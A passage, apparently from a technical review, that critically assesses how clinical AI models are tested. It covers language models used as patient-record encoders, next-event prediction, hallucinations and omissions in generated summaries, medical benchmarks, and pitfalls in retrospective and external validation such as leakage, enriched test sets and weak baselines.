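A clinical expert checked o3's judgments on a random sample of 200. The researchers attribute Me-LLaMA's omissions to its training, which concentrated on medical questions and answers instead of patient records. But Me-LLaMA also builds on Llama 2, an older general model than the others in the table, which may explain part of the gap. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) concludes that there is still no conclusive evidence from everyday practice that medical models consistently do better than general ones. A hospital should probably try a current general model first and pay for further training only if tests on its own notes show a gain.

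### General language models as record encoders

A language model can also make predictions without generating text. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) used one to convert coded records into lists of numbers, then fitted a linear probe to predict each outcome.

Each record was written out as plain text, with one line for each medical code. Each line named the diagnosis, drug or test in words and gave its latest value, if there was one. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, then processed up to 8,192 tokens of this text, together with a short description of the task.

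The researchers compared it with CLMBR-T-Base, a later version of the event model by Steinberg and colleagues. CLMBR-T-Base has 141 million parameters and was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The third model was a set of boosted trees that used counts of codes, test values and several time windows.

The main test was EHRSHOT, which has 15 tasks based on the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. The tasks are to predict long stays, readmission, transfer to intensive care, five abnormal laboratory results, six new diagnoses and the findings of chest X-rays. The second test used 387,464 participants in UK Biobank and covered death, hospital admission and 23 diseases, all within a year. The scores are average AUROCs:

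| Method | EHRSHOT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with probes | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Event model with probes | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Language model and event model combined | 0.788 | not reported |

On EHRSHOT, the differences between the first three are well within the margin of error. The tie is still a good result for the language model, because the event model had the advantage of being trained on records from the same hospital. The combination scored highest, which suggests that each model provides some predictive information that the other doesn't.

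The language model was most useful when labels were scarce, as were the pretrained models that Jeanselme and colleagues tested. With eight positive and eight negative examples per task, it did significantly better than the boosted trees on eight of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks and worse on none. With all the labels, it did better on two and worse on three.

#### Codes the event model had never met

In UK Biobank, the event model could use only 16% of the distinct codes, covering 25% of the recorded events, because the rest had no match in its vocabulary. The language model could use every code that had a description in words. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted the language model to the codes the event model could use, its AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.743, so about half of its lead over the event model came from the larger vocabulary. The best argument for using text is that a hospital with unusual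 codes doesn't have to translate them into another hospital's system first.

#### Time, cost and direct questions

The language model made poor use of information about timing. Its input included only the latest occurrence of each code, without dates, so three heart attacks looked the same as one. Adding dates slightly lowered the average AUROC on EHRSHOT, to 0.765. Using the first occurrence of each code instead of the latest lowered it to 0.721. An undated list may be enough to predict tomorrow's blood test, but it is a weak basis for judging how fast a disease is progressing.

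The language model was also slower, taking almost 22 hours to process the EHRSHOT records, compared with about six minutes for the event model. A hospital that wants new risk estimates for every patient each hour may find the computing too expensive.

Asking a similar model, Qwen3-8B, to answer "yes" or "no" worked much worse than fitting probes. Its average AUROC was 0.611 without examples and 0.636 with two examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning it on 128 examples of each answer raised this to 0.719, still below the 0.733 that probes reached with the same number of examples. So a chatbot's direct answer is a poor test of how much useful information the model has extracted from the record.

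Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Curiosity or MOTOR. CLMBR-T-Base is much smaller than Curiosity's largest model, so matching it doesn't show that a general language model would match the best event models.

### Next Event Prediction

Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), of the company Standard Model Biomedicine, combined the two approaches in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*. They fine-tuned general language models to predict the next event in a written patient history. The training data contained about 200 million events from 1.2 million patients, many of them with cancer. Each example contained a list of dated events in words and an instruction to give the next one.

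Routine tests and vital signs would normally dominate such training, as common entries do in Curiosity's. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled each kind of event in proportion to the square root of its frequency. If laboratory tests are 100 times as common as another kind of event, the model trains on only ten times as many examples of them. The researchers then fitted a probe for each outcome.

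Their summary claims that the method beat specialised record models by 4.6% in AUROC. The detailed results for six diseases in EHRSHOT don't support this:

| Disease | Next Event Prediction | CLMBR-T-Base | Logistic regression on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.65 | 0.729 | 0.678 |
| Lupus | 0.71 | 0.747 | 0.793 |
| High cholesterol | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.720 |
| High blood pressure | 0.72 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
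| Coeliac disease | 0.59 | 0.557 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.82 | 0.813 | 0.856 |
| **Average** | **0.69** | **0.71** | **0.75** |

The paper describes the coeliac result as the state of the art, although plain logistic regression did far better. The test set had only 21 cases of coeliac disease, so any of these scores could be fairly inaccurate. On average, the new method did slightly worse than the older event model and clearly worse than logistic regression.

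The results for cancer survival are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested ten groups of patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, divided by type and stage of cancer. Their model ranked survival times better than a general language model of the same size in eight groups, with an average gain of 0.026 in concordance. In one test, the gain was 0.054 with 1,000 training patients but only 0.009 with 20,000. This is some evidence that training on event sequences helps a language model, at least for the kind of patients it was trained on.

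The paper is inconsistent about how closely the training data matched this test. It describes the data as heavily weighted towards cancer, but later says that the model had no cancer-specific pretraining. Other researchers can't check which description is right because the data are private.

### Errors in generated summaries

Most clinicians encounter these models through summaries. At Stanford, summaries were the most common use of ChatEHR, making up about 30% of requests. Shah and colleagues divide unsupported statements into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. Omissions are a separate problem because a summary can leave out information without containing any false statements.

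A language model can invent a small, plausible detail when it summarizes a record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, a model's summary stated that a patient's diabetes drugs had increased because her disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because she tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened.

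Other errors attach a real fact to the wrong person, time or body part. When Shah and colleagues reviewed errors by hand, they mostly found events in the wrong order, mixed-up test values, actions credited to the wrong person and misunderstood plans of care. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes summaries that listed a drug as already given when a doctor had only considered it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of stroke procedures and found that about 45% of hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body.

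The wording of the prompt can also change the errors a model makes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to describe emergency patients in one sentence. At first, the model often presented events from earlier hospital stays as part of the current visit. The researchers then added to each prompt three sentences that doctors had written about similar patients. In a blinded comparison of 99 cases, emergency physicians preferred the model's sentence in 50 and the original doctor's in 38. The reviewers had only old notes and the patient's main complaint, so they could not confirm anything the original doctor had learned at the bedside, which may have made the doctors' sentences look less accurate than they were.

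#### How often the errors occur

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because studies define hallucination differently. In the study of transfer calls, a model inferred that a patient with cirrhosis and confusion had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Reviewers called this a hallucination because nobody had said it on the call, though a doctor might have drawn the same conclusion. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict definitions wrongly count such reasoning as fabrication.

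It also matters whether hallucinations are counted per sentence or per note, because a low rate per sentence can be a high rate per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in generated notes were hallucinations. The sentences came from 450 notes, so there was about one hallucination for every two or three notes. Reviewers judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

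Three recent evaluations counted different kinds of error separately. Shah and colleagues ran an adapted automated fact-checking system on 719 ChatEHR summaries from late 2025. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports doctors' comments on 100 summaries from another tool, MedAgentBrief. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares how well models and physicians write ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning.

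| Generated text | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR summaries | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary | not counted |
| MedAgentBrief summaries | in 2% of summaries | in 20% | in 25% |
| Ward-round records by GPT-5.1 | 0.24 per record | 0.62 per record | 1.45 per record |
| Ward-round records by physicians | 0.28 per record | 0.42 per record | 0.68 per record |

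Hallucinations were counted differently for the two Stanford tools, so the large difference between them doesn't show that MedAgentBrief is safer. An automated system checked every claim in the ChatEHR summaries against the record, while busy doctors reported what they happened to notice in MedAgentBrief's. The automated system can also be wrong, for example if it fails to find the note that supports a claim. Half of the ChatEHR summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the average partly reflects a smaller number of poor summaries.

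Doctors make these errors too, so a fair comparison must include their error rate. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians reviewed both kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the doctors' averaged 1.82, according to *CuraView* (2026).

The evidence is mixed on whether models omit more than doctors do. In the poisoning study, GPT-5.1 left out about twice as much as the physicians and invented no more than they did. But in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), reviewers at NYU Langone rated the model's summaries as more complete than the doctors', but with more invented content. The tests in both San Francisco and New York covered general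 medical patients with stays of about a week or less, so they are a poor guide to long and complicated admissions.

### Links to the source record

Some tools link each statement in a summary to its source note or test result, which the doctor can open. This makes hallucinations and inaccuracies much easier to catch. If the summary gives a potassium of 5.0 and the linked result is 3.5, the doctor can see the mistake in seconds. The link doesn't prove that the statement is right, since it may lead to a genuine note that doesn't support the claim. The doctor also has to open the link, and trials with clinicians need to test whether doctors do so in practice.

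Doctors cannot use links between a summary and the patient's record to find omissions, because a missing statement has no link. One MedAgentBrief summary correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drugs were prescribed to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor who followed a link from the switch to the drug order would have found the statement accurate, and might still have concluded that the original infection needed more treatment. The doctor who reviewed the summary rated it likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later found no risk.

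Automated fact-checking also misses omissions if it starts from the summary. FactScore, a common metric, splits a summary into separate claims and measures the share that the record supports. A summary containing only the correct sentence "The patient is 62" would score 100%. A developer could improve the score by shortening summaries, even if this left out the patient's allergies.

A check for omissions has to start from the record. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes one for newborns in intensive care. Clinicians defined the items that a good summary should cover, and a language model looked for each item in both the full record and the summary. An item in the record but not in the summary counted as an omission. This works for predictable items such as current drugs and pending tests, but it is less reliable for unusual facts that the clinicians did not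 list.

Kahl and colleagues reviewed doctors' comments on 147 of the summaries from Epic's tool and counted 46 mentions of missing information and five of hallucinations or errors. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes did. Omissions are harder to notice than errors, so doctors may have missed some. But the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, which sometimes limited it to two notes. Newer models can process far more text, so they should at least make fewer omissions caused by this limit.

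### HealthBench, MedHELM and medical exams

Hospitals often compare language models by their scores on public benchmarks. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests replies in 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria, such as whether the reply tells a person with chest pain to seek emergency care. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against the criteria, and the score is the share of available points the replies earn. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at release, 60%, but newer models have since replaced it.

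MedHELM covers a wider range of work. Shah and colleagues describe it as 37 benchmarks based on 121 medical tasks that clinicians reviewed. The tasks fall into five groups: supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, assisting research, and handling administration. Questions with a fixed answer can be scored automatically, while a panel of language models grades longer replies. Most models did well at writing notes and communicating with patients but struggled with clinical decisions.

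Both benchmarks are closer to clinical work than multiple-choice exams. An exam question usually gives all the relevant facts in one paragraph and has one correct answer. A real record may contain thousands of entries, some contradictory, and the most important fact may be missing. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan also warn that exam questions may have been in the models' training data, in which case high scores would partly reflect memorization. They point out that Med-PaLM 2's score of 86.5% doesn't show that it could advise a particular patient on reducing the dose of a diabetes drug. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) similarly criticizes claims that models outperform doctors, because many of these claims are based on narrow tests without the uncertainty of everyday care.

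Even a broad benchmark can't cover everything clinicians will ask. Shah and colleagues used early MedHELM results to choose models for ChatEHR, then sorted users' requests into 849 kinds of medical task. Only 10 of the 20 most common kinds matched a task in MedHELM.

Two small pilots at Stanford show how much results can vary between seemingly similar tasks. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries a language model prepared before appointments were usable. When the team tried to summarise nurses' shifts for patients with chest pain, only one in eight summaries was usable.

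## Testing predictions on held-out records

Before anyone uses a model's predictions on patients, its developers can test them on old records kept out of training. They cut each record off at a past date, use the model to estimate the risk of a later event, and compare that estimate with what happened. This retrospective test is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but small choices in the set-up can make a weak model look strong.

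### Setting up the test

A hospital should make six choices before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the version that flatters the model. For readmission, they could be:

1. Moment of prediction: discharge, using only entries that staff could see by then.
2. Eligible patients: all adults who leave a ward alive, except transfers to another hospital.
3. Outcome: an unplanned hospital stay.
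4. Time window: 30 days, with a rule for patients who die or whose records end early.
5. Baselines: the score the ward uses now, and boosted trees trained on the same information.
6. Measures: ranking, calibration, and the number of correct alarms among the patients nurses have time to call.

Researchers should select test patients using only what staff would know at the moment of prediction. Waxler and colleagues broke this rule when they tested Curiosity's forecasts of how many visits patients would make in a year, because they included only patients who had another encounter after that year ended. This ensured that the records were long enough, but it also excluded everyone who died or moved away during the year. A hospital can't select today's patients this way, because it doesn't know who will return after the year ends. The published results for visit counts may therefore not hold for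 people near the end of life, who often need a lot of hospital care.

Records that end early cause a similar problem by distorting the measured outcome rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a stroke within three years, and half of the other 900 leave the database before the three years are up. If the test keeps all 100 strokes but drops the 450 incomplete records, the stroke rate appears to be 18% instead of 10%, and a well-calibrated model will seem to understate the risk. Standard survival methods can correct for this if patients leave for reasons unrelated to their health.

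### How many alarms are right

Suppose a model finds 80% of the patients who will develop a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who won't (its specificity). The table shows what happens when a hospital applies it to 10,000 patients:

| | 1% develop the disease | 10% develop the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop it | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 80 | 800 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
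| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 47% |

The model is equally good at telling the patients apart in both columns. Only the prevalence, the share of patients with the outcome, has changed. The general formula for the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what the alarm leads to. If it leads to a phone call, the clinic might accept up to 19 false alarms for every true one. Each false alarm then does 1/19 as much harm as a true alarm does good, so the 990 false alarms cancel out 52 of the 80 true ones. The net benefit is the same as finding 28 cases with no false alarms. If the alarm leads to an unpleasant scan and the clinic would accept only nine false alarms for every true one, the false alarms would cancel out 110 true ones,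 more than the 80 it has, so the clinic would do better to scan nobody.

The same arithmetic explains why AUROC and PR-AUC can rank two models differently. Suppose models X and Y are tested on the 10,000 patients with 1% prevalence. Among the 100 patients each model ranks highest, X finds 30 cases and Y finds 15. By the time each has raised 990 false alarms, X has found 60 cases and Y has found 80. AUROC is the average share of cases found across all false alarm rates, from 0% to 100%. The top 100 patients cover less than 1% of that range, so Y has the higher AUROC if it stays ahead further down the list. PR-AUC gives much more weight to the top of the list, where X is better. A clinic that can call only 100 people should choose X because it finds twice as many cases in the top 100.

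A PR-AUC score also needs to be compared with the outcome's prevalence, which is about what a model would score by guessing at random. In the Curiosity study, the prevalence of a first dementia diagnosis within two years was 0.6%, and the largest model scored 0.152, about 25 times the score expected from random guessing. For an outcome that affects 15% of patients, the same score would be barely better than random guessing.

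### Test sets with added cases

Testing predictions of rare outcomes on a random sample requires many patients. In the Curiosity data, the two-year prevalence of alcohol use disorder was 0.3%, so a random sample of 5,000 patients would contain only about 15 new diagnoses. Waxler and colleagues therefore added cases to their first-diagnosis tests until each had about 500. This raised the prevalence from 0.3% to 9.3% for alcohol use disorder and from 1.0% to 9.4% for heart attack.

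Precision measured directly on such a test set would be far too high. With the sensitivity and specificity above, 45% of heart attack alarms would appear correct, but the true figure is 7.5%. Waxler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each added case less weight, so that a patient with a heart attack counted as about a tenth of a patient. Their published PR-AUCs therefore reflect the real prevalence.

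The corrected scores are still imprecise. For alcohol use disorder, each healthy patient counts as much as about 34 cases, so a few healthy patients ranked near the top can greatly change the PR-AUC. The largest model scored 0.072 and the best task-specific model 0.027, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't make clear whether the added cases were new patients or copies of existing ones. If they were copies, the scores are based on only about 15 people with the disorder.

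Other tests measured whether Curiosity could tell similar diseases apart, using only patients who had one of the diseases. For most of the liver, pancreas and rheumatic diseases tested, the largest model gave more than half of the patients at least a 10% risk of the right diagnosis by the final prediction. This result measures sensitivity. Because the tests included no healthy people, they can't show how many false alarms the same 10% threshold would raise in an ordinary clinic.

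### Repeated diagnoses counted as new ones

Chronic diseases appear in a record again and again. Suppose a patient receives a first diagnosis of dementia and the code then appears at 10 later visits. A model that copies old diagnoses into the next visit will predict 10 of the 11 entries, a recall of 91%, but it will miss the first diagnosis, the only one for which a prediction could have given early warning of the disease.

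Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*. They used the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health from 2013 to 2023, training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 70% of the patients and keeping the rest for validation and testing. The model estimates the probability that each of 42,337 tokens will appear at the patient's next visit, rather than predicting one token at a time.

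To discourage copying, the researchers reduced the weight of repeated entries in the training loss. If a token has already appeared c times in the patient's history, its weight when it appears again is:

weight = max(δᶜ, minimum weight)

With δ = 0.5, the first entry of a diagnosis has a weight of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, and so on down to the minimum weight. All entries have equal weight when δ = 1.

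Rajamohan and colleagues also introduced the on-time rate, which is the share of patients flagged no later than their first recorded diagnosis, among those who develop the disease and whom the model flags at some point. For both dementia and pancreatic cancer, reducing the weight of repeats raised the on-time rate but lowered overall precision and recall. A developer who looked only at precision and recall would have chosen the model that was better at copying. They chose δ = 0.5 as a compromise.

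The on-time rate can also mislead, because it leaves out patients whom the model never flags. Suppose a model flags 80 patients, 40 of them on time, for a rate of 50%. If a new version flags only 50 patients, 30 of them on time, the rate rises to 60%, but ten fewer patients receive a timely warning. A report should therefore also give the share of all new cases that the model flagged on time.

Another difficulty with the next-visit test is that the model receives the date of the next visit as an input, which a doctor making a forecast may not know. A visit in three days suggests a different kind of problem from one in a year.

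#### Predicting dementia and arthritis of the knee

Rajamohan and colleagues then tested predictions of first diagnoses two and five years ahead. They removed patients who already had a relevant code. They compared the model, without further training, to a BERT-type model that they had fine-tuned for each task:

| First diagnosis | AUROC, next-visit model | AUROC, fine-tuned model | PR-AUC, next-visit model | PR-AUC, fine-tuned model |
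|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 2 years | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Dementia, 5 years | 0.781 | 0.721 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 2 years | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 5 years | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The researchers concluded that their next-visit model matched and sometimes exceeded the fine-tuned model. That conclusion is fair for AUROC, especially as the next-visit model needed no labelled examples. But the fine-tuned model had the higher PR-AUC on all four tasks, and for dementia the gap was more than a fifth, so a memory clinic with few appointments might well prefer it.

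The scores don't measure calibration, and the method makes good calibration unlikely. The model gives a separate probability for each of the dozens of codes that define dementia. The researchers combined these by adding their logits, where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). If two codes each have a 1% probability, the chance of at least one is between 1% and 2%, but adding the logits and converting back gives 0.01%. The result may still rank patients well, but nobody should present it to a doctor as a patient's risk of dementia.

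RAVEN, the group's 2026 successor to this model, is trained in much the same way, so any test of it should also report new diagnoses separately from repeated ones.

### Inputs that contain the answer

Leakage occurs when the input contains information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, calls it the largest risk in studies of patient records.

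One way Curiosity's encoding can leak answers into a test is by placing diagnoses at the start of an encounter. If a woman arrives with chest pain at 9:00 and the doctor diagnoses a heart attack at noon, a record cut off at 10:00 would already include the diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues avoided this in their tests of similar diseases by ending the record at the visit's opening tokens, before any diagnosis.

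The length-of-stay test may be less reliable because all the models received the patient's primary diagnosis along with the history up to admission. Doctors may settle on that diagnosis only after days of tests, so it could include information from later in the stay. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same information, but their errors could be larger in real use.

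Laboratory results can also leak future information into a prediction. Curiosity's encoding places each result at the time staff collected the sample. If a nurse takes blood on Monday and the laboratory reports an antibody level on Friday, a prediction made on Tuesday would use a result that nobody had yet. The developers could prevent this by using the time of the report, which Cosmos has for 99.5% of results.

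Leakage often shows up as implausibly high accuracy, or accuracy that rises sharply just before the event. A simple check is to end every record a day earlier and repeat the test. If the AUROC for a disease that develops over years falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the last day probably contained information about the diagnosis itself.

#### When the doctor already suspects the disease

Some inputs are available in time but make the prediction useless. If a doctor orders a scan of the pancreas, a model can correctly raise the risk of pancreatic cancer, but the doctor has already considered it. The absence of a test also carries information, because doctors order tests selectively. According to the 2026 review, a model that learns from these gaps can come to depend on how one institution works.

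Curiosity's results fit this worry, though they don't prove it. Its ability to tell similar diseases apart generally improved as the diagnosis approached, which could be because the illness had progressed or because doctors were already investigating it. Rajamohan and colleagues tried to exclude cases already under investigation by removing patients diagnosed within a year of the prediction, so their two-year task covers only diagnoses in the second year. This makes the test usefully harder, but a clinic can't exclude these patients because it doesn't know who they are. A better report would keep everyone and give separate results for diagnoses in the first three months, the rest of the first year, and later.

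### When the code is wrong

Retrospective tests usually treat diagnosis codes as the true outcome, but the codes can be wrong. A doctor who wants to rule out lupus may enter a lupus code with the test order, so the record shows the disease in someone who never had it. To reduce such errors, Waxler and colleagues required at least two codes from separate encounters to count a diagnosis in some of their tests.

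Waxler and colleagues required less evidence of chronic disease in simulated timelines than in real patients' records. In the tests of first diagnoses, a real patient counted as having a disease only if the code appeared at two outpatient visits, or at one emergency or hospital visit. A simulated timeline counted if the code appeared once in any of these settings. A single mistaken outpatient code could therefore make a simulated timeline count as a case, but not a real patient, which would push the estimated risks up. This affects calibration more than ranking, and Waxler and colleagues published calibration curves only for the number of visits.

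A definition can also be too broad. The NYU list of dementia codes includes unspecified degenerative disease of the nervous system and mild cognitive impairment, which many patients have without ever developing dementia. It also counts a prescription for a dementia drug as a case. A model could score well on this task by predicting mild memory problems.

More data won't reveal these faults, because the same codes appear in the training and test records. Someone has to read a sample of full records, including the notes. If clinicians read 100 records coded as dementia and find that only 70 patients have it, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 7%, before allowing for the cases nobody coded.

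### Weak baselines

A model's score means little without a simpler method's score on the same task for comparison. If a dementia test includes 30-year-olds, ranking patients by age will separate most people who develop dementia from most who don't. Waxler and colleagues restricted their dementia test to people aged 60 or over to make it harder. Rajamohan and colleagues describe no such limit and report no baseline that uses only age, or age and counts of past codes. Without such a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the AUROC of 0.814 comes from the model's use of the record.

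Their fine-tuned model may also have been weak. It scored 0.731 for predicting dementia within two years, while the task-specific model in the Curiosity study scored 0.933 despite the age limit. The tasks differ because the Curiosity test included diagnoses in the first year, which are easier to predict, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the fine-tuned model.

The other comparison was with Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model, which the researchers asked to list future diagnosis codes. For dementia within five years, its precision and recall were both 1.8%. This was a poor test of what a language model can do, because the prompt required "bold and confident predictions" and the model had to shorten long histories to summaries of at most 500 words. Asking for a direct answer also works much worse than fitting a probe, as Hegselmann and colleagues found with another model.

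A baseline can also lose because it has less information, like the models in the Curiosity study that received only counts of tokens.

### What the 2023 review found

Weak tests were already common when Wornow, Xu and colleagues reviewed 84 models published before March 2023, including 50 language models for clinical or biomedical text and 34 models of patient records. Their review, *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (2023), was mentioned earlier under its preprint title.

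Nearly all the language models had been trained on the same two sources: MIMIC-III, with about two million notes from one Boston hospital's intensive care units, and PubMed, a database of medical research articles. About half had never been tested on clinical text. Developers tested the models of patient records on so many different tasks that the results were hard to compare. Even the same task, such as predicting heart failure, could be defined differently in different papers.

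Wornow and colleagues listed six claimed benefits of foundation models: better accuracy, less need for labeled data, easier deployment, new kinds of application, the ability to combine types of data, and new ways for people to use the models. Almost every study tested accuracy, and a fair number of the patient-record models were tested with little labeled data. There was little evidence for the other four benefits.

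The review also criticised the usual accuracy measures because they assume a hospital can act on every prediction. Wornow and colleagues recommended measuring precision and recall among the top K patients, where K is the number staff can see.

Since then, developers have tested models on far more patients and tasks, but the emphasis on overall accuracy has changed less. Curiosity's main results are still AUROC, PR-AUC and average error, none of which shows how many patients a team of a given size would help.

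### Five checks for simulated timelines

Stanford researchers Bedi, Fries and Shah proposed more specific checks in a January 2026 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models*. They summarised it for a wider audience in Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026). Their main point is that models like Curiosity and ETHOS simulate patient timelines, so the share of simulated timelines with a readmission is not guaranteed to match the share of patients who are readmitted.

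When a hospital fits an older type of model, such as a logistic regression, to past readmissions, the fitting procedure makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate in the training data. Next-token training has no such step for readmission, so any agreement between the predicted and observed rates has to come from getting thousands of smaller predictions right.

The table lists the five checks, with an example of what each could catch:

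| Check | What the tester does | Example of a fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Performance by event frequency | Reports results for common and rare events separately | Good scores for routine visits hide failures on rare diseases |
| Calibration | Compares predicted risks with how often events happen | Patients given a 30% risk have the outcome only 15% of the time |
| Timeline completion | Reports how often simulations fail to finish | The model drops the futures with the most hospital care |
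| Shortcut audit | Looks for reliance on administrative codes, such as discharge codes | The model recognises a planned return instead of a worsening illness |
| Out-of-distribution validation | Tests very different patients without retraining | The model works only where its training data came from |

Separating events by frequency matters especially for simulation, because a limited number of timelines gives noisy estimates for rare events. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a model that answers questions directly instead of simulating timelines. They pretrain the model on questions that name a medical code and a period of time, and it then answers new questions in the same form.

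Curiosity has some encouraging calibration results. Waxler and colleagues grouped patients by predicted risk and measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. For the largest model, the gap was 1.7 percentage points for having no hospital admission within a year and 4.3 points for having no office visit. It was 0.4 points for three or more admissions, but a small gap is easy to achieve when an outcome is rare. These results cover only visit counts, in patients chosen partly because they had later encounters.

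Waxler and colleagues don't report what share of timelines were completed for each task, though this would be easy to do. They explain how they discarded or retried unfinished timelines, but a reader can't tell whether this affected 1% of timelines or 30%. They should also break down the completion rate by how ill the patients were, since timelines could fail for most of the sickest patients even if few failed overall.

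A hospital can check whether a model relies on a shortcut by removing a group of codes from the input and running the predictions again. If readmission scores drop sharply without the codes for discharge arrangements, the model was probably relying on decisions that staff had already made. Such reliance might be acceptable for planning beds, but not for finding patients who need more care. Removing one code at a time may not reveal the shortcut, because related codes can carry the same information.

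The last check needs data from elsewhere, where accuracy often drops. None of the five checks would catch a badly defined outcome or a weak baseline, so they can only supplement the basic set-up of a test.

### Questions that nobody has tested

When a model has many uses, an average over all the tests can hide a dangerous failure.

An average across tasks can hide poor results on some of them. Across the ten tasks for patients with high blood pressure, the largest Curiosity model's AUROC was on average 0.008 higher than that of the best task-specific model. It had clear gains for kidney disease, of up to 0.064, but losses for stroke. For stroke within three years, Curiosity scored 0.840 and the task-specific model 0.867. A hospital that adopted Curiosity for all ten tasks because of the average would get worse stroke predictions. Reports should therefore list every task, show the worst results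 as prominently as the best, and emphasize outcomes where a missed case does the most harm.

Even a complete list covers only the questions that the developers thought of. If users can ask about 1,000 outcomes over five time windows in ten groups of patients, there are 50,000 possible questions. A model that is reliable on 99% of them is still unreliable on 500, and its answers to those look like all the others. A doctor who asks for the two-year risk of kidney failure in young women with lupus gets a percentage even if nobody has tested the model on that question.

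Curiosity did well at predicting worsening kidney disease in people with diabetes, but this is only weak evidence that it would do well in people with lupus, because lupus damages the kidneys in a different way and the patients are younger.

A hospital could restrict users to questions on which the model has passed a test, although this would remove much of a general model's appeal. It could also run a retrospective test automatically whenever someone asks a new question. The software would find similar patients in past records, calculate their risks using only the data available at the time, and show the doctor how those risks compared with what happened. This would work for common outcomes, but if the records contain only 12 earlier cases, the software should withhold the percentage and display a message that there are too few cases to judge the prediction.

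## Checking other hospitals, later years and patient groups

Patients in a held-out test usually come from the same hospitals and years as those in the training data. A model can do well on them partly because it has learned how those hospitals worked at that time. To check for this, external validation tests the model on records from other hospitals, and temporal validation tests it on records from after the training period. Both tests should also include separate results for different groups of patients.

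### Why accuracy changes

A new hospital may have older or sicker patients. Its doctors may also record the same illness differently, for example by entering a heart failure code at every visit instead of only when they treat it. If one emergency department measures lactate in nearly everyone with a fever, and another only when a doctor is worried, the same lactate token is a much stronger sign of danger in the second. Treatment also affects outcomes, so a hospital that sends nurses to patients' homes may have fewer readmissions among equally ill people.

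The same things change over time within one hospital. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, and COVID-19 had no code before 2020. If a new drug prevents many readmissions, a model trained on older records will overstate the readmission risk for patients who take it.

The model may not use all of the new hospital's records. CLMBR-T-Base, the event model pretrained at Stanford, drops any code outside its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues found that this vocabulary covered 83.1% of laboratory events in their intensive-care data from Boston, but only 12.6% of vital signs and 4.8% of drug events. They also cite an earlier study in which, compared with models pretrained at each hospital, CLMBR-T-Base processed 30.9% fewer coded events at the Boston hospital and 50.9% fewer at a second hospital. The model still gives a risk for every patient, so a doctor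 would not notice the missing events.

### Correct ranking with wrong risks

Suppose hospital A develops a readmission model that gives each patient a risk of either 5% or 30%. Hospital B, which has better follow-up care, then uses the model on 1,000 similar patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Readmitted at A | Readmitted at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
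| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |

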